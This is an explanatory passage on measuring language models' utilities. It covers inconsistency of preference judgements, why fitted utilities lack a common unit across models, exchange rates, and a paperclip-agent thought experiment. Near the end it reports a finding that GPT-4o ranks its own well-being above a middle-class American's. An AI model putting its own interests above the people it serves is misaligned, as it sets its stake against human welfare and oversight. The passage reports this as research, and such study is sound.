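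A model's answers can also be inconsistent when the questions take different forms. If a model judges one flight to be worth $50 more than a second, and the second $30 more than a third, it should judge the first to be worth $80 more than the third. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether a single utility function in dollars could account for all of a model's answers about flights, rented apartments and hotel rooms, and reports that the answers are not self-consistent. The models were using a person's words to estimate what that person wanted, so the inconsistency is in their judgements about someone else's utility.

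### Comparing one model with another

An exchange rate has a clear meaning within one model and for one way of asking the questions. Like the value of a statistical life, it does not depend on the scale of the utilities. An auditor can use it to check whether a model's answers favour one country, and can repeat the check after retraining.

Fitted utilities have no common unit across models. If saving a life has a utility of 2 in one model and 1 in another, with "no change" at zero in both, the first model does not necessarily care twice as much. The size of the utilities depends partly on *temperature*, a setting that controls how much chance enters a model's answers. Doubling the temperature halves the logarithm of the odds between "A" and "B", so a model that chose one outcome 88% of the time would then choose it about 73% of the time. If the variances stayed fixed, the fitted gap between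 the outcomes would shrink by roughly half. The model would then appear to care half as much about everything, although its exchange rates would be about the same.

Researchers can still compare the models' priorities. A model that trades ten American lives for one Japanese life has different priorities from a model that trades them one for one. Mazeika and colleagues used a similarity measure that ignores the overall size of each model's utilities, and found that larger models' utilities were more alike. Researchers cannot tell from either comparison whether an outcome matters more to one model than to another.

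GPT-4o ranks its own well-being above a middle-class American's, but this finding describes only GPT-4o's ranking. The American might rank the two the other way round, and neither ranking shows who would gain more, or whether GPT-4o has any well-being. Training can also reverse such a preference without affecting the American. When Mazeika and colleagues retrained a small model on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

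Someone could measure an exchange weight, w, for the paperclip game in the same way, by asking a language model to choose between lives and paperclips. The result would be that model's own w, with no more authority than any other arbiter's. Asking the two players would not help either, since neither would give up anything for what the other wants. Humanity's w would be zero, and no finite w would be large enough for the paperclip agent.
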